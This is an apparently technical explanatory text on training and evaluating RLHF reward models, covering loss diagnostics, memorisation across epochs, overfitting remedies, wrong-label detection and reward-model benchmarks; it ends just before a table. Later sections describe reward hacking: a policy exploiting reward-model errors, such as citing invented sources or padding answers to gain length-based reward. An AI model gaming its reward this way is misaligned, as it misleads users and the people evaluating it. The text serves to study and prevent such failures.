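Almost any reward model should be able to memorise 20 pairs of different texts. If the loss on them stays near 0.693, the fault is probably in the program. Software may have frozen the parameters by mistake, as Haque and colleagues found in policy training. The program may also be cutting off both answers, which happens if it keeps only the first 512 tokens of each prompt and answer combined and the prompt alone is longer than that. The two inputs are then the same, so the loss is exactly 0.693.

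If the model can memorise 20 pairs but its loss stays almost flat on the full run, the model may be too limited or the labels too inconsistent. In *OR ELSE*, Rane, Tyagi and Manry (2026) froze a 1-billion-parameter language model and trained only a small score network of about a million parameters on top. After three epochs on 8,000 pairs, the model ranked just 60% to 61% of its own training pairs correctly. If the reward differences are all the same size, 60% accuracy means a loss of at least 0.673, so the curve could look flat even though the program worked. The low accuracy could come from the frozen features, inconsistent labels or too little training. Training the language model's own weights on the same pairs would test whether the frozen features are the cause.

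Rane and colleagues also lowered the learning rate along a cosine curve. When such a run is 90% complete, the rate is about 2% of its starting value, so the loss levels off whether or not the model could still improve.

Training loss curves are normally jagged when batches are small. If 75% of people make the same choice on every pair, even a model that predicts this probability exactly has a loss of 0.288 when the annotator agrees with the majority and 1.386 otherwise. Its average loss over a batch of 16 pairs has a mean of 0.562 and a standard deviation of 0.12, which falls to 0.04 with 128 pairs. Averaging over neighbouring batches smooths out this noise. If the loss on a fixed set of pairs also jumps between saved versions of the model, the parameters are moving too far at each step and a lower learning rate should help.

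Swapped labels can be hard to spot in the loss curves. If the program swaps preferred and rejected answers only in the held-out set, the held-out loss rises as the training loss falls. But if it swaps them in both sets, both curves look normal, because the model learns to prefer the answers that people rejected. Reading a few high-scoring and low-scoring answers would quickly reveal the mistake.

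### Other quantities in the log

Lambert suggests watching whether the *reward margin*, another name for the reward difference, grows as a small reward model trains. Growth is a good early sign that the model is learning. Later it is ambiguous, because the margin can also grow while the loss gets worse. In the table of equal-sized differences above, the mean reward difference rises from 0.40 to 1.20 as this happens. Logging the mean separately for training pairs and held-out pairs is more informative, since a widening gap between them suggests memorisation.

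The range of the scores shows whether a few extreme answers account for the growth. Some networks limit this range by design. *PEBBLE* (2021), which describes a method for teaching simulated robots from comparisons, keeps each step's score between −1 and 1. Its segments can be 50 steps long, so two segments' totals can still differ by almost 100, easily enough for near-certain predictions. If a language model that gives each answer a single score had the same limit, the scores of two answers would differ by less than 2. The model could then give a choice a probability of at most 0.881, so its loss could not fall below 0.127, and a curve that levels off there has reached the limit of the score function.

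The *gradient norm* is the length of the gradient vector. Each pair's weight in the gradient shrinks as the model assigns the label a higher probability. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calls this a form of implicit hard-example mining.

The gradient norm can rise while the training loss falls, because the norm depends on more than this weight. It also depends on how sharply the scores respond to changes in the parameters, and on how much the gradients of different pairs in a batch cancel.

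### The staircase and what it reveals

During the first epoch, every batch contains pairs that the model has not trained on, so the training loss is close to a held-out loss. The second epoch repeats the same pairs. If the model has memorised some of their labels, the loss drops suddenly at the start of that epoch and again at the start of the third, so the curve over several epochs looks like a staircase.

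In *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026), Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova found this pattern in reward models for two public datasets of chatbot conversations. The first, PRISM, contains about 57,900 preference pairs from roughly 1,400 people, who scored answers from 21 language models on a scale of 1 to 100. From the second, Community Alignment, they used 137,000 pairs from about 770 English-speaking users, who picked the best of four answers, all from the same language model.

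For each dataset, the researchers trained 25 reward models on different subsets. They started from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, trained it for one epoch to imitate the preferred answers, and then trained it as a reward model for three epochs with AdamW and low-rank adapters. Each user's data appeared in 20 of the 25 training sets and was held out from the other five. Splitting by user kept one person's tastes from appearing in both the training set and the held-out set, which would have inflated the held-out results.

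The 25 training curves were very similar. The loss dropped sharply after each epoch, while the average gradient norm rose sharply. Apart from a short warm-up, the learning rate was constant, so the schedule cannot explain the drops. The researchers continued five runs for 10 epochs, and the loss kept dropping after each epoch.

| Dataset | Held-out accuracy after one epoch | Held-out accuracy after three epochs |
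|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 65% | 63% |
| Community Alignment | 72% | 69% |

Held-out loss was also best after one epoch, and longer runs had substantially worse held-out results. A fall of two or three points in accuracy is small but unlikely to be due to chance. Each PRISM run had about 11,600 held-out pairs, so an accuracy of 65% would have a standard error of about 0.4 points if the pairs were independent. Pairs from the same user are not independent, so the real standard error is somewhat larger.

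The researchers deliberately trained past the best point to study memorisation. The loss values in the PRISM runs are not comparable with 0.693, because the loss included a margin of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the gap between the user's two scores. If the margin were subtracted as in Llama 2 and a quarter of the pairs had each value, equal scores from the reward model would give an average loss of about 0.99. A further penalty kept the model's scores centred.

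### Which pairs did the models memorise?

To measure how much the models had memorised a pair, Verhoeven and colleagues compared the models that had trained on it with those that hadn't. If the first group gives the human's choice an average probability of 0.95 and the second group gives it 0.55, the pair's *counterfactual memorisation* is the difference, 0.40. For most pairs, both groups gave the human's choice a high probability, and few pairs were strongly memorised.

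The researchers then fitted a small network to predict memorisation from features of each pair, such as length, politeness, refusals and the strength of the user's preference. These features explained 39% of the variation in memorisation for PRISM and about a third for Community Alignment.

Preference strength had the clearest effect on how well the models fitted their training pairs. The more strongly a user preferred an answer, the higher the probability the trained models gave it. Preference strength made much less difference on pairs absent from training. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the models used their capacity on easy pairs, increasing reward differences where it was already safe to do so.

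The margin in the loss could have caused part of this result in PRISM, since it directly rewards larger differences on pairs with strong preferences. The Community Alignment results are better evidence because users gave no scores that the loss could use as a margin. The researchers instead estimated preference strength from how consistently different users chose the same answer, and preference strength was again the best predictor of training fit.

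The result seems to conflict with the gradient formula, which gives hard pairs the most weight. This may be because the gradients of easy pairs point in similar directions and add up, while those of disputed pairs partly cancel, but the study did not test this. Verhoeven and colleagues argue that a reward model should do the reverse, learning general rules for obvious pairs and memorising difficult ones. That makes sense for a subtle pair with a correct answer, but on a controversial question, memorising one annotator's choice would only fit the model to the disagreement.

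The models also memorised traces of how each dataset was collected. In PRISM, the best predictor of memorisation was which language model had written each answer. The reward models had learned to recognise the styles of popular models, and had to memorise the pairs in which a user preferred an answer from a less popular one.

In Community Alignment, the reward models did much worse on held-out pairs from users with no more than secondary education. These users' English and choice of topics did not stand out, but almost all of them came from a second round of recruitment. Verhoeven and colleagues suspect that the models had memorised a trace of the recruitment. The group may also simply have different preferences. Education and recruitment round overlap almost completely, so the two explanations cannot be separated in this dataset.

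Length and compliance were the other main shortcuts. On new pairs, the models tended to favour longer, more complex answers that did what the user asked. They ranked pairs correctly when people also preferred such answers, but had to memorise cases where people preferred a refusal or a short answer. In some of the most strongly memorised PRISM pairs, the preferred answer was a single word. Flattery and agreement with the user mattered little overall, although the models did poorly on new pairs where only the preferred answer accepted the user's framing without question.

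A smaller repeat on PRISM with a 3-billion-parameter model gave similar results. The larger model memorised slightly more and did not do much better on new pairs. The study trained with adapters, which earlier research suggests leads to less memorisation than full training, so the effect could be stronger in fully trained reward models. The researchers caution that their results show only associations between features and memorisation, and that five held-out runs per pair give noisy estimates.

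### Rules for stopping

The most direct rule is to measure held-out loss at regular intervals, save the model each time, and keep the version with the lowest loss. It is better to measure several times per epoch than once, since the lowest loss may come mid-epoch. The held-out set also has to be large enough to detect small changes in accuracy. Lambert suggests 50 to 200 examples for quick tests of small reward models. At 70% accuracy, the standard error is 6.5 points with 50 pairs and 3.2 points with 200. A set of this size can reveal a broken run, but it could easily miss the decline of two to three points that Verhoeven and colleagues found.

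Comparing two saved versions of the model on the same pairs reduces noise, because only pairs that switch between right and wrong affect the difference in accuracy. If 20 of 200 pairs switch, the standard error of that difference is about 2.2 points. The lowest of many noisy loss measurements tends to be too optimistic, so the final result should come from a separate set of pairs.

For a small model, the engineer can use *cross-validation* instead. The engineer divides the labels into ten parts, trains ten times with a different part held out each time, and picks the number of updates with the best average result. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) uses this rule for a variant of the Bradley-Terry model that rates players. By design, more updates never raise the variant's training error, but too many make its predictions on test data worse. Ten extra runs take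 little compute for a model with one rating per player, but usually too much for a large language model.

Language models are usually trained for a fixed number of epochs, and Lambert describes a single epoch as the most common practice. The results on PRISM and Community Alignment support this practice. But a single epoch can still repeat answers. If a person ranks nine answers to one prompt, each answer appears in eight pairs, so the model trains on it eight times. One epoch can also be too short if the dataset is small or the learning rate is low. If the held-out loss is still falling at the end of the epoch, that is a reason to continue.

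Another rule is to stop training once the model ranks a chosen share of its training pairs correctly, for example 97%. This rule needs no held-out labels and saves time when the reward model is refitted after every new round of feedback. It works best when a program generates consistent labels from a known reward. With human labels, it can force the model to memorise. If 75% of people make the usual choice in every pair, a model that always predicts that choice matches about 75% of the training labels. To reach 97%, it must also fit at least 88% of the remaining labels.

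Christiano and colleagues adjusted the strength of an L2 penalty to keep the held-out loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. If the held-out loss is 0.60 and the training loss is 0.30, the ratio is 2, and a stronger penalty is needed to reduce memorisation. If the losses are 0.62 and 0.60, the ratio is 1.03, and a weaker penalty lets the model fit the labels more closely. The rule controls how closely the model fits during training, so it doesn't determine when to stop.

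The ratio has to be read together with the losses themselves. A model that has learned nothing has a loss of 0.693 on both sets and a ratio of 1. If the floor is 0.562 and the held-out loss is 0.62, the permitted training loss runs from 0.41 to 0.56. The lower end is well below the floor, so the upper limit on the ratio allows a fair amount of memorisation. When both losses are tiny, such as 0.03 held-out and 0.01 in training, the ratio can be large even though the gap is too small to matter. The 2017 study's allowance for random answers largely prevents this, because it keeps the loss on any clear choice above 0.05.

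### When new labels keep arriving

All of these rules assume a fixed set of labels. In the 2017 training loop, people label new behaviour while the policy is still learning, so the reward model trains on a growing dataset and its loss can rise even when its parameters don't change. If the average loss is 0.40 on 500 old comparisons and 0.75 on 100 new ones, combining them raises the average to 0.458. Training then lowers the average until the next labels arrive.

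The lowest achievable loss can also change during training. Early clips may show one robot falling over and another standing up, and annotators rarely disagree about which is better. Later clips may show two robots that both walk well, so annotators will disagree or call a tie more often. Choosing pairs on which several reward models disagree also makes the new comparisons harder than average. The loss may therefore rise late in training because the pairs are harder, even if the model is still as accurate on the older ones.

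Separate loss curves for each round of labels help to explain a high loss on the newest round. If the loss on a held-out set from the first round stays level, the new behaviour is unfamiliar or hard to judge. If that loss rises as well, the model is losing some of what it had learned. Measuring the loss on each new batch of comparisons before training on it gives a held-out result for the policy's current behaviour without setting aside any labels.

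In one set of *PEBBLE*'s simulated robot tasks, new feedback arrived every 20,000 steps, or about every 20 episodes. Each update to the reward model changes what the policy learns, which changes the clips that people see next. The loss can therefore settle only for the labels collected so far, and it has no final value until the policy stops changing or people stop labelling.

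## Why do reward models overfit, and what limits it?

Most pairs in a preference dataset have only one label, which is weak evidence of how people in general would choose. A reward model that trains for long enough can still assign that label a probability close to 1, and its loss on held-out pairs then rises.

### The infinite-score problem

If people choose A over B in $k$ of $n$ comparisons, the loss on those comparisons is lowest at a reward difference of

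$$\Delta = \log\frac{k}{n-k}.$$

When A wins every time, $n-k$ is zero and no finite reward difference minimizes the loss, because increasing the difference always lowers it. A single comparison is always unanimous, and a few comparisons often are. If 73% of people prefer A, two answers agree 61% of the time, five all agree 21% of the time, and ten all agree 4% of the time.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, illustrate overfitting with three options whose true scores are 1, 0 and 0. People therefore prefer option 1 to either of the others 73% of the time. The dataset compares options 1 and 2 a thousand times, but options 1 and 3 only once. Option 1 beats option 2 about 731 times, so the fitted difference between their scores is close to 1, with a standard error of 0.07. The single comparison between options 1 and 3 has a 27% chance of favoring option 3. If it does,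 minimizing the loss pushes option 3's score infinitely far above option 1's. A policy that picks the highest-scoring option then picks option 3, whose true score is 0, because of one label out of 1,001.

If option 1 wins the single comparison, the order is right but the gap is far too wide. With a gap of 10 instead of 1, the average loss on new comparisons of options 1 and 3 would be 2.69, while the lowest possible is 0.58. With a gap of 10 in the wrong direction, the average loss would be 7.31.

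Zhu and colleagues prove a theorem based on the example. For any dataset size $n$ above 500, there is a three-option problem in which, with probability at least 0.09, the fitted model's expected loss exceeds that of the true scores by an arbitrarily large amount. In their construction, each comparison has a $1/n$ chance of involving option 3. The probability that exactly one comparison involves it is at least 0.36, and option 3 wins that comparison with probability at least 0.26, so the probability of both is at least $0.36 \times 0.26 \approx 0.094$.

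The theorem depends on option 3 becoming rarer as the dataset grows. If every pair keeps a fixed share of the comparisons, the fitted scores converge to the true ones as $n$ increases. Some pairs can be missing, as long as chains of comparisons connect all the options. The theorem also assumes that training runs to its limit. At a gap of 10 in the wrong direction, the rare pair would raise the average loss over all 1,001 comparisons by only 0.007. An engineer could easily miss this increase on a loss curve, even though the policy would already be choosing the wrong option.

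In language-model data, nearly every pair is rare, since people usually compare two particular answers only once. The model has some protection against overfitting because it scores all answers with the same parameters, so a label on one polite refusal is also evidence about other polite refusals. This protection weakens when the network is large enough to recognise individual answers and memorise their labels.

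### Where the one-epoch rule comes from

Stopping training early limits how far the scores can spread. Zhu and colleagues analysed a single step of gradient descent from equal scores and found that each option's score is then proportional to its wins minus its losses. If option 3 won its only comparison, option 1 has a net count of 461, option 3 has 1 and option 2 has −462, so option 1 ranks first. But the net count depends on how often an option was compared as well as how good it is. An option that won 60 of 100 comparisons scores twice as high as one that won all of its 10.

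This result does not carry over to Adam, which divides each gradient by its typical size. If each option has its own adjustable score, Adam's first step on the whole dataset raises the scores of options 1 and 3 by the same amount. Option 1's score then levels off as it approaches the best fit, while option 3's keeps rising and becomes higher. Because of this effect, the theorem does not explain why one epoch of Adam works, though the effect should be weaker in a network, where answers share parameters.

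The one-epoch rule for language models goes back to OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which notes in a footnote that the reward model tends to overfit after a single epoch. The researchers used this to explain why shuffling together the pairs from different rankings had caused overfitting within one pass, since each answer then appeared in several updates. Keeping each prompt's pairs together gave much better held-out accuracy and loss, and it saved computing time because the network processed each answer once instead of once per pair.

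The same paper gives a reason not to rely on held-out loss alone. OpenAI's language model also overfitted after one epoch of training on human demonstrations, but the researchers trained it for 16 epochs because this improved both its reward-model scores and people's ratings of its answers. A reward model whose held-out loss is rising could likewise remain useful if it still ranks answers well.

Later experiments mostly support the rule. Zhu and colleagues trained reward models of 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on pairs from a public Anthropic dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. The models started to overfit after one or two epochs, but on a dataset of summaries, held-out accuracy barely fell. In their 2026 memorisation study, Verhoeven and colleagues also got the best held-out results after one epoch.

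Researchers have recently followed the one-epoch rule partly out of habit. Wang and colleagues at Nvidia cite Zhu and colleagues for the rule, but they applied it to their yes/no model only to keep the comparison with their Bradley-Terry model fair. Their results therefore don't show whether the yes/no model would have overfitted with more training. They trained their generative reward model with reinforcement learning for three epochs.

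Small datasets can need many more epochs. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) describes reward models trained for 30 to 50 epochs on 2,835 examples. One epoch in batches of 24 would have given only 118 updates. The researchers kept the version that did best on a separate development set, which may have trained for fewer epochs than the full run.

### Why small networks can train for longer

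Reward models for robots and games are trained on each label many more times. In the 2017 Atari experiments, Christiano and colleagues typically processed one label for every 10 steps of policy training. Over 50 million steps, they processed 5 million labels from 5,500 comparisons, using each about 900 times. They cycled through the latest 3,000 labels so that new behaviour had enough weight in training.

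This is less harmful than 900 epochs would be for a language model. A robot's reward model applies the same small network to a short list of physical measurements at each of a clip's 15 to 60 steps, so memorising a clip is harder than recognising an answer by its wording. The network also starts from random weights, so it needs many updates before it can fit even the broad pattern.

The labels are often more accurate too. When a program labels clips according to a known reward, a pair's single label is always correct. Training may still make the score difference too large, but it moves the difference in the right direction, and normalising the scores removes much of the excess. With human labels, the 2017 study relied on regularisation, which discourages the model from fitting individual labels closely. It also kept collecting labels on new behaviour, which could correct earlier mistakes.

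### Penalties on weights and scores

The three-option example shows what different remedies do when option 3 has won its only comparison by chance. In the calculations below, each option has its own score. Option 1's true score is 1 higher than option 2's and 1 higher than option 3's.

| Training method | Option 3 minus option 1 | Option 1 minus option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | Infinite | 1.00 |
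| Assuming 10% random answers | Infinite | 1.13 |
| Label smoothing of 10% | 2.20 | 0.78 |
| L2 penalty of 0.1 on the scores | 1.74 | 1.00 |
| Penalty of 0.1 on squared scores in every comparison | 1.00 | 0.68 |

All three methods that give a finite gap still rank option 3 first. They make the mistake smaller, but they cannot detect that the only label about option 3 was misleading.

The L2 penalty works well here because the program adds it once to the total loss, so it restrains a score based on one comparison much more than a score based on a thousand. Raising the penalty above about 1.5 would put option 1 back in first place. In a real network, the penalty applies to the weights instead of the scores, so it favours rules that fit many pairs with small weights over special cases that need large ones. A penalty that is too strong also shrinks real differences. Weight decay has little effect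 in one epoch of training a large language model, so early stopping probably does more to limit overfitting there.

A penalty on the squared scores in every comparison grows with the number of comparisons, so it also shrinks the difference between options 1 and 2, which the data determine well. Some engineers instead penalise the square of the two scores' sum. This keeps the scores centred on zero but does not limit the difference between them, since scores of 50 and −50 add up to zero.

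Dropout is another way to discourage memorisation. At each training step, it switches off a random share of the network's units (half in the 2017 Atari models), so predictions cannot depend on a few units that respond to a particular clip. Dropout also makes training noisier, so the network may need more steps to learn.

### Ensembles and pessimism

The three reward models in the 2017 study trained on different random draws from the comparisons. Each had about a 63% chance of drawing a given label, so a mistaken label has about a 25% chance of affecting all three. A model that didn't draw the label scores the behaviour based on the other comparisons it drew. An ensemble of three takes three times as much compute to train and run, and each model trains on fewer distinct labels.

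The 2017 study removed parts of its method one at a time, but those tests cannot show how much the ensemble or the L2 penalty reduced overfitting to labeling mistakes, because the synthetic labels contained none. Removing the ensemble also meant choosing pairs at random, since a single model has no disagreement to measure. The test without the L2 penalty kept dropout, which can also limit overfitting.

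Another remedy, pessimism, lowers the scores of options that people have rarely compared. In a simplified version, the deduction is one divided by the square root of the number of comparisons, so it is 1 for an option compared once and about 0.03 for one compared 1,000 times. Subtracting it from an infinite fitted score has no effect, so pessimism needs a limit on the scores. The mathematical guarantee that Zhu and colleagues cite also requires the best option to appear in a fixed share of the comparisons.

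In their simulation, which used a single random seed, 60 comparisons among 10 or 20 options and no limit on the scores, pessimism failed to prevent overfitting, and the policy ended up with a bad option. The right deduction is also hard to calculate for a neural network, because two answers that nobody has compared may still share many features.

### Softer labels

The 10% error assumption from the 2017 study caps the loss on a wrong label, but the loss on a single comparison still falls forever as the gap grows. *Label smoothing* prevents this by mixing the opposite answer into the label. With a smoothing of $\alpha$, the loss is

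$$-(1-\alpha)\log\sigma(\Delta) - \alpha\log\sigma(-\Delta),$$

which is lowest at $\Delta = \log\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$, or 2.20 for $\alpha = 0.1$. The cost is that smoothing treats every label as equally doubtful. In the table, it reduces the difference between options 1 and 2 from 1.00 to 0.78, although 1,000 comparisons support the larger figure.

Iterative data smoothing, the method that Zhu and colleagues propose, tries to soften only the labels with little support. After each epoch, it moves every label part of the way towards the model's own prediction:

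$$\text{new label} = (1-\beta) \times \text{old label} + \beta \times \text{predicted probability}.$$

With $\beta = 0.7$, a label of 1 becomes 0.72 after one epoch if the model predicts a probability of 0.6. If the prediction stays the same, the label falls to 0.64 after the next epoch. A pair with many comparisons changes the scores quickly, before its labels have moved far from 0 or 1. A pair with only one comparison barely changes the scores, so its label drifts towards 0.5 and stops affecting them.

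In tests on the Anthropic dataset, held-out loss kept falling with this method, while ordinary training overfitted. A policy trained on the smoothed reward model also kept gaining true reward for longer. These results have important limits. A 6-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels, drawing each at random with its Bradley-Terry probability, so the data contained none of the systematic errors that people make. The researchers also found it helpful to return to the best saved version after each epoch, which by itself helps keep the loss from rising.

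The method still needs a stopping point because it can settle only when every label is 0.5 and all scores are equal. Zhu and colleagues tried a variant that gives less weight to pairs whose predicted preference is uncertain. This variant can settle at the true scores, but it did worse in early experiments and also overfitted.

Letting a model correct its own labels can also reinforce a shortcut it has learned. If it has learned that longer answers are better, smoothing will weaken the labels of people who preferred a short one, and those labels may be the only evidence in the dataset against the shortcut.

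### Finding wrong labels

Collecting more comparisons makes up for a shortage of data, but it doesn't correct a process that produces wrong labels. Random mistakes mostly shrink the fitted reward differences. If 10% of answers were random, an option that people prefer 73% of the time would win 71% of its comparisons, and the fitted difference would fall from 1.00 to 0.89. Systematic mistakes are worse because they can reverse the order of the options, no matter how many labels there are.

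Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, looked for doubtful labels by training ten reward models on the same Anthropic data in different random orders and averaging the ten reward differences for each pair. The average was negative on about 25% of the training pairs, meaning that the models, on average, favoured the rejected answer even though they had trained on the label. In one such pair, a user had asked how to study for a test, and "That's a tough one" was labelled as better than a paragraph of useful advice. The average difference for that pair was −5.86.

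The researchers then ranked the pairs in a validation set by average difference and had GPT-4 label them. GPT-4's labels matched the human labels for 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest averages, 54.4% of pairs with averages near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the lowest averages. If GPT-4's labels were all correct, reversing the human labels in the lowest group would fix 418 labels and make 82 wrong. Reversing the labels of pairs with averages near zero would add slightly more errors than it fixed, so smoothing suits those pairs better.

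Wang, Zheng and colleagues also trained a new reward model on each tenth of the data, sorted by average difference. Models trained on the two lowest tenths did worse than guessing on the validation set, and reversing the labels in those tenths improved the results. Models trained on the next two tenths learned almost nothing. The highest tenth was useful but not the best. Training loss on it quickly fell to zero while validation loss rose, and the researchers concluded that the model was learning surface patterns. Smoothing the labels in this tenth slowed the fall in training loss and improved accuracy.

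They also used the average differences as margins in the loss. For two answers with equal scores, the gradient is 0.50 without a margin, 0.95 with a margin of 3, and 0.12 with a margin of −2. Margins therefore give clear preferences more weight and doubtful labels less. Adding margins to all the data improved validation accuracy. But margins do not limit the scores, and they widen the gaps on the clearest pairs, where margins alone helped only slightly. Margins worked better combined with smoothing.

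GPT-4 then compared answers from policies trained on four versions of the corrected reward model with answers from a policy trained on the ordinary one. On harmlessness, three of the four won 59% to 69% of comparisons and lost at most 10%, while the fourth mostly tied. On helpfulness, they won 20% to 28% and lost 16% to 21%, so the corrections made little difference.

The vote can be wrong because the ten models share their training data and its biases. If most annotators were fooled by confident but false answers, all ten models may learn to score such answers higher, and the vote would then go against the careful annotators' labels. The models had also trained on the labels they were used to check, so a model that had memorised a wrong label could count it as correct. Checking each pair only with models that had not trained on it would avoid this second problem.

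Another approach is to keep only judgements that several people support, as Wang and colleagues at Nvidia did for their yes/no model. They tested filters of different strictness by varying how similar the annotators' points had to be.

| Similarity required | Judgements kept | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 95,000 | 82.8 | 72.3 |
| 0.8 | 33,000 | 83.6 | 76.3 |
| 0.9 | 11,000 | 81.9 | 73.7 |

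The middle setting beat one with nearly three times as much data, which suggests that the extra judgements hurt overall. It also beat the strictest setting, so too much filtering can hurt too. The differences on RM-Bench are small, and JudgeBench has only a few hundred pairs, so part of its 4-point drop could be chance. The test also changes the quantity and quality of the labels together, so an experiment that reversed a known share of labels would show more directly how many mistakes a reward model can tolerate.

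### Error or real disagreement?

A label is wrong if the person who gave it would change it after a second look or a fact check. Preferring the answer that named Jacob Zuma as president of South Africa would be such an error. Other pairs have no correct label. In an example from Wang, Zheng and colleagues, a user wants a running routine. One answer asks what kind of running interests the user, and the other asks what kind of program the user wants. The ten models' average difference between the two answers' scores was 0.003, and a person could reasonably pick either. On questions of taste or politics, people may firmly prefer opposite answers.

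InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, but that rate alone can't tell us whether the disagreements came from carelessness, near-ties or different values. Showing labellers some of the same pairs again would help. If they repeat their own choices 95% of the time but agree with others only 70% of the time, most of the disagreement comes from different values. If they repeat their own choices only 70% of the time, carelessness and near-ties are enough to explain it.

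Ouyang and colleagues tested whether their reward models had overfitted to the labellers who supplied the training data. They divided the labellers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The models predicted the training labellers' choices with 72.4% accuracy and the held-out labellers' choices with 69.6%. The small gap suggests that the models had mostly learned judgements the labellers shared. But OpenAI had selected these labellers with a screening test, so the result may not apply to a less selected group. Each group also contained several people, so a minority view present in every group would not have widened the gap.

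Reversing labels that reflect real disagreement, rather than mistakes, creates a new error. If 70% of people prefer answer A and 30% prefer answer B, the reward difference that minimizes the loss is 0.85. Reversing the minority's labels makes the data unanimous, and the best difference becomes infinite again. A vote among reward models cannot prevent this, because most of the models can predict the opposite of a label whether it is a mistake or a sincere minority preference.

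## Which tests before policy training predict that a reward model will work?

A low held-out loss means that a reward model predicts people's choices well on behaviour similar to what they labelled. Policy training then makes the policy produce more of whatever the reward model scores highest, including kinds of output that were rare or absent in the labelled data.

### What an average hides

Suppose that in each pair, 75% of people prefer the same answer, and a reward model predicts this exactly, so its held-out loss is 0.562. Now suppose that in one pair out of 1,000, one answer cites an invented source. People always reject that answer, but the reward model scores it 5 points above the other. The loss on such a pair is 5.007, which raises the average from 0.562 to 0.567. With 10,000 held-out pairs, chance alone moves the average by about 0.005, so engineers would not notice the increase.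 Ranking accuracy falls from 75% to 74.9%.

A policy that simply maximised the score would cite invented sources in every answer. Training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting policy $\pi_0$, which limits this. If $r(y)$ is the score of answer $y$ and $\tau$ is the strength of the penalty, the best trade-off between score and penalty is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\tau}.$$

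Suppose the starting policy invents a source in 0.1% of its answers, and the reward model scores these answers 5 points higher than all the others. With $\tau = 1$, their share rises to 13%. With $\tau = 0.5$, it rises to 96%, although the reward model and its held-out loss are the same.

A short calculation gives the general rule. Let $D(y)$ be the share of answer $y$ in the labelled data, $\pi(y)$ its share in the policy's output, and $e(y)$ the size of the reward model's error on it. Then

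$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,e(y) = \sum_y \frac{\pi(y)}{D(y)}\,D(y)\,e(y) \le \max_y \frac{\pi(y)}{D(y)} \times \sum_y D(y)\,e(y).$$

If the policy never makes any answer more than twice as common as it was in the data, the reward model's average error on the policy's answers is at most twice its average error on the data. If the policy gives only answers that made up 0.1% of the data, the limit rises to 1,000 times, so an average error of 0.005 on the data allows an average error of 5 on the policy's answers. For answers that people never labelled, there is no limit. These are worst cases, but policy training pushes towards them because it makes answers with inflated scores more common.

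### Ranking accuracy, and on whose outputs

Ranking accuracy needs to be compared with its ceiling, the highest accuracy possible given how much annotators disagree. The rate at which annotators agree with each other usually understates that ceiling, just as it misleads about the lowest possible loss. InstructGPT's labellers agreed 72.6% of the time, so the ceiling could be anywhere from 72.6%, if they all agreed on some pairs and split evenly on the rest, to about 84%, if every pair were equally hard. The reward models' 69.6% accuracy on new labellers may therefore have been much further below the ceiling than the agreement rate suggests. Collecting several labels per pair makes the test more reliable. If 75% of people make the usual choice, the majority of five annotators makes it about 90% of the time.

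The result of a test also depends on which outputs engineers use. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, trained five reward models to guide the same language model, the policy. They varied the share of training pairs that came from the policy rather than from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of answers by other models. The reward model trained only on the policy's answers correctly ranked 66.0% of test pairs from the policy and 63.0% of those from UltraFeedback. The one trained only on UltraFeedback correctly ranked 58.7% of the policy pairs and 76.2% of the UltraFeedback pairs.

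Anyone choosing by a test on the public pairs would pick the second of these by a wide margin. In the policy training that followed, reward models that scored well on the public pairs but badly on the policy's own answers worked poorly and tended to cause over-optimisation.

### Benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of labelled examples that anyone can use to test a reward model. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built one, *RewardBench 2*, from 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions that people had asked chatbots. New prompts matter because earlier benchmarks often took theirs from the tests researchers later use on the trained policy.

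For most prompts in RewardBench 2, the reward model scores one correct answer and three wrong ones, and it passes only if the correct answer scores highest. Random guessing scores 25%. This is stricter than a test on pairs. If each wrong answer outscores the correct one on 10% of prompts, accuracy is 90% on pairs but can be anywhere from 70% to 90% in this format, depending on how many of the mistakes fall on the same prompts. Reward models typically score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench.

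Five of the six subjects use this format. For factuality, some of the wrong answers come from a language model told to make subtle errors. The instruction-following questions add a condition that a program can check, such as "Answer without the letter u". The final score is the plain average of the six subjects, and it hides large differences. These are results for three of the models that Malik and colleagues tested:

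| Model | Maths | Precise instructions | Factuality | Focus | Safety | Ties | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 77.6 | 66.3 | 84.6 | 98.4 | 96.7 | 81.2 | 84.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, asked to judge | 89.8 | 61.9 | 75.5 | 80.5 | 88.1 | 81.1 | 79.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 67.2 | 37.5 | 76.7 | 91.7 | 96.9 | 81.8 | 75.3 |

The first model had the highest average in their table, but the second would look like the better choice for training a policy to solve mathematics problems.

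Scores from different papers are not always comparable. For example, *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) drops the Ties questions, sets aside 500 of the remaining 1,763 for development, and tests on the other 1,263.

Malik and colleagues also trained reward models and found that training for more than one epoch could improve the benchmark score, although the usual advice is to train for only one. The score can improve even if the held-out loss rises.

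### Length and style

Reward models can learn shortcuts, such as a preference for long answers, so engineers test for them directly. The simplest test is the correlation between an answer's length and its score. A positive correlation does not prove that the model is at fault, because people may prefer longer answers when they contain more useful detail. A weak correlation does not rule out a shortcut either. Oprea and Bâra measured this correlation on a public set of chatbot comparisons, along with refusal, toxicity and similarity to the prompt, and found that each feature had little effect alone but that combinations of features influenced the preferences the model learned.

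Giving these four features to the reward model as extra inputs raised its score for separating preferred from rejected answers from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84. But if length is an explicit input with a positive weight, a policy can raise its reward by padding its answers.

A controlled test keeps the content of an answer the same and changes its style. RM-Bench does this with pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. In its easy pairs, the correct answer is the longer or more elaborately formatted one. In its hard pairs, the incorrect answer is. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) includes scores for a range of reward models, four of which are:

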